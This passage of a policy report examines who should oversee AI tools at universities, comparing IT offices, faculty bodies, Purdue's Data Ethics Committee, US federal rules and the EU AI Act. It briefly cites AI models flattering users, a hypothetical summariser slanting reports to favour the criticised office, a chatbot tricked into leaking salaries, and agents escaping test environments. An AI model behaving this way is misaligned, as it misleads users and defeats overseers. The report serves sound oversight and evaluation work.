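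Members use the same wording but sign separate contracts, so a supplier that rejects a term risks only one city's business. Joint purchasing would give them more leverage because the supplier would risk losing every member at once. University systems already buy this way for all their campuses, but so far they seem to have used it mainly to get better prices and data terms. Even with a completed FactSheet, the employee in one city who could not tell which performance figures were acceptable would have the same trouble.

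### Writing a value down and checking it

A contract that requires truthful answers creates a legal duty for the supplier, but it doesn't make the model truthful. The supplier may believe that the model complies and be wrong, as OpenAI was about the GPT-4o update.

If a supplier publishes its standing instructions for the model to be neutral, the buyer learns what the supplier wanted, but not whether the model will be neutral. Training also shapes the answers, and the model may follow the instructions on some subjects but not others.

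Tests are better evidence, though how much they show depends on how many are run. If a tool slants a proportion *p* of its summaries, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A department that ran 100 tests and found no slanted summaries could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 3%. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 clean tests. The result also applies only to summaries like those tested, which is why M-25-22 calls for test data that resembles the data the tool will handle in use.

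The two courts in the Anthropic case saw this uncertainty differently. In California, Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before using it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss hidden biases. At the appeals court's hearing in May, one judge said that the model was "still unpredictable", and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had cited much the same weakness when it argued that Claude wasn't ready for autonomous weapons. A buyer that thinks it can't check a model well enough has to rely on its opinion of the supplier, and the Pentagon had a poor opinion of Anthropic.

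The supplier has a similar problem. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and no technical control enforces the company's two prohibitions. If the Pentagon had agreed to them, Anthropic would have had to trust it to comply.

A university can avoid some of this by replacing a requirement for fair summaries with one it can measure. Its contract could say that when the university tests the tool on invented complaints, summaries written for the criticised office must include as much of the criticism as summaries written for outsiders, within a stated margin. The contract could also let the university leave without paying for the rest of the contract if the tool failed twice. The university would need to write new complaints for each test, because a supplier that had seen the old ones could train the tool to handle only those.

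## Who else could make these decisions?

A contract that lets a university test its complaint summariser is of little use unless someone runs the tests and can withdraw a tool that fails. The IT and security offices could do this, but so could a faculty senate, a review committee, or an official carrying out a legal duty.

Whoever makes these decisions needs to know something about how AI systems behave, see how people are using them, and have the power to stop one. They also need to work fast enough that staff don't give up and open free accounts.

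### The case for IT and security

IT and security offices are better than anyone else at stopping the use of a system. They can close an account or block a site within hours, whereas a senate or committee that votes against a tool has to ask IT to remove it. These offices also see more of what people use, because most contracts, logins and logs pass through them. Like everyone else, they miss free accounts and many small purchases.

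Committees are also slow. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and withdrew it less than a week later, so a committee that met monthly would probably have discussed it only after that.

These offices could learn how AI systems behave, which would meet the usual objection that they know little about it. Adding questions to an existing review also costs less than setting up a new body. The University of Victoria's *Questions for PIAs involving AI* is a short list for privacy impact assessments, which the Canadian university uses to check how a system handles personal information. Four of its seven main questions are about the model's behaviour: whether its results are predictable and reproducible, how the supplier trained it for fairness, whether testers have tried to force it to behave in unintended ways, and how the supplier corrects it if it drifts. Any privacy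 or security office could quickly copy these questions, but it would still have to judge which answers were good enough.

A security office also doesn't know what a good summary of student complaints looks like. An IT office that judges a tool it provides has a conflict of interest. Kentucky's draft regulation would make that problem worse by letting the CIO write, apply and enforce the AI policy.

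### Faculty and staff

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional association that also bargains for faculty at some universities, wants faculty and staff to have much more control over these decisions. AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) starts from its 1966 statement on university government, which gives faculty primary responsibility for curriculum and instruction. AAUP argues that this responsibility includes AI and other educational technology. One member told AAUP that administrators had badly damaged teaching and research by "making what they thought was only a tech decision".

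AAUP's main evidence is a survey it emailed to 5,000 randomly chosen members in December 2024. It received about 500 replies in two weeks. Of those who replied, 71% said that administrations overwhelmingly lead decisions and initiatives on AI, and 85% were at least somewhat concerned about how their institution was introducing educational technology. About 90% reported AI initiatives at their institution, but AAUP found that these had not led to clear policies.

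Nine in ten people invited to take the survey didn't answer, and those who did may have felt more strongly than the rest. AAUP warns that the results may not represent its members or academic workers in general. Some figures are also hard to use. AAUP puts the share who thought AI had damaged enthusiasm for their jobs at 76% in one place and 38% in another, perhaps because only one figure includes milder answers.

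AAUP's 71% figure is easier to believe because respondents to the EDUCAUSE survey most often named institution-wide leadership as the authority on AI rules. But the figure is weak evidence about IT offices, since AAUP asked about administrations as a whole.

In May 2026, Academe Blog's *From the Editor* (2026) repeated AAUP's complaint that administrators sign technology contracts without consulting faculty governance bodies. Campus technology chiefs have a more positive view, and most of those in Flaherty and Custer's survey thought that IT had effective channels to academic affairs. Both groups could be right, because academic affairs usually means the provost's office, and a provost may be well informed while the faculty senate is told nothing.

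The AAUP proposes a committee of faculty, staff and students, each elected by their own group. The committee would take part in every stage of a purchase and press for an assessment of the tool's impact before the university decided to buy. The university would fund the committee to keep evaluating tools after buying them. It would also agree in advance to cancel contracts for systems that the committee found "harmful or unhelpful", which would give the committee a power that few faculty bodies have now.

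The American Federation of Teachers, a large union, similarly calls for unions and shared-governance bodies to have a "binding, formative role" in AI policy in its *Key Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If an AI product affects something that the employer must bargain over, such as workload, the union wants to negotiate before the university buys it. If the employer has no duty to bargain over the product itself, the union still wants to bargain over its effects.

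A union that can only object after a decision has been made is slower than a committee. At Cal State, the labour board's hearing on whether the university should have negotiated with the union opened about 17 months after the first ChatGPT contract, when Cal State had already renewed the deal.

Faculty and staff know best whether a tool does good work. One respondent to the AAUP survey reported finding major errors when using AI for scientific medical work, errors that a security review would probably miss. Students would know best whether an AI reply had answered their complaint.

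However, they don't always know when they are using AI. Only 15% of AAUP's respondents said they had to use AI at work, but nearly 81% had to use systems such as Canvas, which manages courses, or Google's office software. Parts of these systems use predictive analytics, so AAUP suspects many people don't realise they are using AI-enabled tools. That is plausible, though many people wouldn't call predictive analytics AI.

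It is also unclear whether an elected committee would look for misaligned behaviour. AAUP's report is mostly about workload, jobs, privacy, surveillance, bias and academic freedom. It recommends that the committee prohibit or restrict any technology that significantly intensifies people's work. A summariser that saved staff time by giving them flattering summaries would pass that test. The committee could still call the tool harmful, but only if someone showed it that the summaries were slanted.

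The University of North Alabama already has a milder version. Its *Artificial Intelligence Committee* sets guidelines for adopting AI products such as chatbots for students, because these might need more review than other software contracts. To change university policy, the committee has to send a proposal through the ordinary shared-governance procedure. This keeps faculty involved without giving them control of the contracts.

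### Purdue's Data Ethics Committee

Purdue University, in Indiana, has given its standing Data Ethics Committee real power over AI without taking away its security staff's authority. The committee grew out of a board the university created during the COVID-19 pandemic to oversee decisions such as contact tracing. According to Purdue's *Purdue Executive Data Council Updates Goals, Strengthens Data Ethics Work*, it took its present form in 2025. It draws on specialists in data security, law, accessibility and policy, and includes undergraduate and graduate students.

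Purdue University's *Artificial Intelligence Use (VII.A.5)* (2025), the policy behind this arrangement, is part of the university's rules on acceptable use of technology. The CIO and the provost are jointly responsible for it, and the CISO oversees how the university carries it out. To use sensitive or restricted data with AI, a person must use a tool on the approved list for that data and get the committee's approval for the particular use. A staff member who wanted AI to summarize two hundred student complaints would therefore probably have to explain what the summaries were for, which an approved list alone doesn't require.

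Purdue University sorts requests by risk and answers those for simple tools, such as writing assistants, within five business days. Urgent requests, and those that closely resemble something the committee has already approved, take up to two weeks. Medium-risk and high-risk uses go to the full committee, which meets on the first Tuesday of each month and needs the applicant's answers at least a week before. A request that just missed the deadline could wait about six weeks. That is slow, but the applicant would get an answer, which Lavinda did not.

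The committee's goals for the year suggest that it has struggled to make decisions quickly. Purdue University's *Data Governance Committees* lists three: keeping vote delays from holding up projects, having enough members present for every vote, and deciding what to do when members vote late.

### Purdue's vendor questionnaire

When a request involves a supplier, the university recommends that the supplier fill in Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire*. It has 18 questions, compared with the 321 that SaltyCloud counted in the HECVAT. Each Purdue question has a weak sample answer and a strong one. The introduction warns suppliers against phrases like "human in the loop" unless they name a specific role, control or piece of evidence.

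The table shows four of the strong sample answers and how much each would help with misaligned behaviour. They are examples of what the committee wants to read, so a supplier doesn't have to use the same numbers.

| Topic | Strong sample answer | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Staff tried to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries, succeeded twice in ten attempts, and changed its instructions | A model that users can manipulate | Bad behaviour that nobody provoked |
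| Overrides and error thresholds | Users flag bad answers for IT to review, and the system pauses if the error rate passes 5% in a week | Visible mistakes, including an agent that exceeds its task | Answers that users like |
| Updates | The current version stays frozen until the new model passes an internal test | A change like the GPT-4o update, if the test covers flattery | Faults that the test doesn't cover |
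| Performance | Staff rated 50 meeting summaries 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy | Obvious errors | Omissions that staff don't notice |

The red-teaming answer is far better than a promise that the model has safety features, but it leaves out whether anyone repeated the test after the fix. Even ten failed attempts to repeat the trick wouldn't prove much, because a trick that still worked a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

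How strict the 5% threshold is depends on how the university counts errors. If it counts only the answers that users flag, and users flag one bad answer in ten, half the answers could be bad before the system paused. Users might flag almost none of the flattering answers.

The version freeze is the questionnaire's most useful idea about alignment because it makes reapproving a changed tool a routine test, at least for software that lets the university pin a model version.

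The performance answer is the weakest of the four because it relies on staff ratings and on how often staff accept a draft unchanged, and a flattering summariser would score well on both.

No question directly covers flattery, gaming a target, or false reports of finished work. Exceeding a task gets more attention, since the question on overrides covers emergency stops. Suppliers could mention any of these problems under foreseeable harms or known limitations, and Purdue's checklist tells them to attach evidence such as model cards. Purdue is therefore one of the few universities whose reviewers should routinely see a developer's test results.

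The *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, goes further by requiring suppliers to state whether the organisation can ask them to run more bias, fairness or safety tests, and how long these would take. The questionnaire, which a working group reviews, also requires suppliers to disclose who carried out earlier evaluations and whether those evaluators were independent. If Purdue added the question about further tests, it could ask a supplier to compare summaries written for different readers.

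Purdue's committee reports that most suppliers make many claims but don't provide evidence for them, and it tells staff to get documents that support the claims. A committee that sends forms back for this reason is reviewing them as well as collecting them.

The committee's power to stop a system is harder to judge. It can refuse a use, and the applicant can appeal with more documents or a changed plan. But Kenny Wilson, who co-leads the committee and is also the university's director of AI and automation, said that "no one wants to stop the work that's being done". The university's article about the committee gives no figures on refusals. The co-leaders may well get better results by negotiating than by rejecting applications, but the article doesn't give enough information to tell.

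The committee also sees the use an applicant describes, which may differ from what people do a year later. It can begin monitoring if someone reports a concern, but a slanted summary is unlikely to prompt a report. Such a summary would also do little damage to the university's reputation, one of the harms the committee must consider.

Faculty may have lost some influence in the change from the earlier board to the present committee. A 2024 Purdue University page describes a board that could approve or reject uses of analytics and had a balance of faculty and administrators, including three faculty members on staggered terms. The university's article on the present committee mentions specialists and students but no seats reserved for faculty.

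### A mixed group at Boston College

Boston College chose a wider range of people for a group that will write policy. In October, *BC creates Data & AI Governance Working Group* (Hayward, 2026) listed its 11 members. Only one comes from central IT, though another directs planning and information systems for the facilities department. The others include a lawyer, a librarian, the controller, a business analytics professor, the associate dean for the core curriculum, and the heads of student services and research protections. The head of student services might ask whether a summary of complaints favors the office that ordered it. The group has no student members.

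A group with mixed membership may still have much the same agenda as a security or procurement office. This group's instructions start from the need for secure, accurate and "properly classified" data, and its AI policy will cover use, privacy, intellectual property, supplier evaluation and tolerance for risk. But the group must also write core values for AI use, and the executive vice president wants protections for human decision-making, so it could go beyond those offices' usual concerns.

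It will present its findings in late spring 2027, more than six months after the university announced the group. That is a reasonable time for writing a policy that people will accept, but Boston College will still need somebody to make the daily decisions in the meantime.

### What US agencies must do

A law or central rule can require tests even if a local office wouldn't think of them. Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety, or access to education, jobs and government services. An agency can't avoid the label just by having a person approve the decision.

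Agencies must do seven things for each high-impact use:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects likely results in the real world;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review;
- monitor the system in use, including for changes made after its introduction;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
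- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

The memorandum requires agencies to test even models they didn't build, which many buyers assume they can't do. An agency without access to the model must test it another way, such as by putting questions to the service and examining its answers. The agency must also reassess a system after an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading, as a change like the GPT-4o update might.

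The formal power to stop a system is strong. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply. But the chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. Small, short pilots are exempt if the same official certifies them. At some agencies that official is also the CIO, so the decision can return to IT. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary that outsiders can check.

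These rules might not apply to the complaint summariser at all. If an agency used the summaries to decide which benefit claims to reopen, it would probably have to follow all seven. If a manager read them to prepare a monthly report, the agency probably wouldn't have to, even if the summaries consistently left out complaints about that manager.

### What European universities and public bodies must do

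The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission gives the example of automated systems that review applications, transcripts and test scores for admission. The Act's high-risk list also covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a tool that proposes grades could qualify. A complaint summariser doesn't obviously fit either category.

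Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. This requirement falls well short of the negotiation that the American unions want, but staff would at least know about the tool before their employer started using it.

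Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups the system may harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The body must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when the facts change. Few security reviews start with the question of who might be harmed, so the assessment adds to what they cover.

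*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article, argues that these duties are a minimum, while the Act fixes the duties on providers for the whole EU. On this reading, national authorities could demand more from a university than the Act does, but not more from the company that sells it the system.

The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The date for education, employment and public services is now 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments that postponed the rules also softened the duty to train staff, so deployers must now support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

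The European Union's amended text gives older systems more time to comply. A system already in use before the rules begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The law firm Cooley presents 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general. But the date appears in the paragraph on existing systems, so a public university that buys a new admissions system in 2028 would be unwise to rely on it.

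The amendments also let a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment in the rights assessment. This saves work but makes it likely that the privacy office will write both, so people who mostly handle data may end up answering the law's questions about harm to students.

### Research, and AI that a university builds itself

Universities already have research ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the US, which approve research that involves people and can stop a project before it starts. NC State University (2025) tells researchers that its board doesn't regulate many aspects of research using AI, although much of that research still needs its approval. Whether a study needs approval depends mostly on whether it involves human participants or their private information. Under US federal rules, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's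 findings among the study's risks.

A research ethics board reviews only research. A psychologist would need its approval to show students a deliberately flattering chatbot and study their reactions, but the student services office could give the same students a chatbot that happened to flatter them without telling the board.

Some AI work may also escape review by both the ethics board and the IT office. Suppose a computer science group trains a model on public text and runs agents on its own server. The project has no human participants, no supplier and no restricted data, so it may not trigger an ethics review, a purchasing review or a data approval. Most groups would do no harm, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both found that agents can get out of test environments built by specialists. M-25-21 doesn't cover AI used for basic research or for most applied research, and the EU's AI Act also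 exempts research.

Models that a university builds for its own administration can also go unreviewed. A planning office might use student records to predict who will drop out, which the ethics board doesn't count as research, and there is no supplier to fill in a questionnaire. In *Ethical Oversight of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, Kane and Davis (2026) present a case study from Washington State University and argue that a diverse committee should oversee such work, not just "developers or a few technical people". That seems right, because the people who build a model are the least likely to doubt its purpose.

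Purdue closes part of the gap. Its policy requires an IT review for any AI tool that isn't on the approved list, including tools that staff develop themselves. The policy defines AI as generative AI and large language models, so it wouldn't cover an older kind of statistical model that predicts dropouts. The committee's review process is broader, covering AI that uses university data or makes decisions on people's behalf, but it might still not cover a lab that trains a model on public text. The IT office is the most likely to notice such a project because the lab usually needs its computers or network. When the office provides them, it could ask whether the agents have internet access.

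### Comparing them on the four points

| | Knowledge of AI behaviour | Power to stop a system | Sight of actual use | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT and security | Limited, though staff can learn | Strong on the institution's own accounts and network | Logins, logs and most contracts, but not whether the answers are good | Hours to block a tool, often weeks to review one |
| Faculty and staff bodies | Good on whether the work is right, uneven on how models behave | Weak, unless they win the right to cancel contracts | Good in their own work | Slow, especially after a contract is signed |
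| Committee like Purdue's | A mix of specialists, with evidence from suppliers | Can refuse a use, but needs IT to enforce the refusal | The planned use, and problems that people report | Five working days to about six weeks |
| Duties in law or central rules | Depends on who does the tests | Strong, with waivers and exemptions | Monitoring, logs, appeals and feedback | Years to write and take effect |
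| Research ethics boards | Mainly about the effect on participants | Strong over the studies they review | Approved research only | Too specialised for everyday tools |

IT has the most power and can act fastest, while faculty and staff are the best judges of whether a tool does its job. A university can combine these strengths by letting faculty and staff decide when a tool should stop and leaving IT to switch it off. At Purdue, the committee approves the use and the security staff watch for violations.

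The combination works badly if every decision has to wait for the committee. A university could let IT pause any tool immediately, on a report from anyone, and require the committee to confirm or reverse the pause at its next meeting. The head of the department that uses the tool would bring the evidence about its work. Pauses would be easy to get, so the university would need an alternative for tools that people depend on. But a student who thought an AI summary had misrepresented a complaint could get a quick response, even if the security office had found nothing wrong with the tool.
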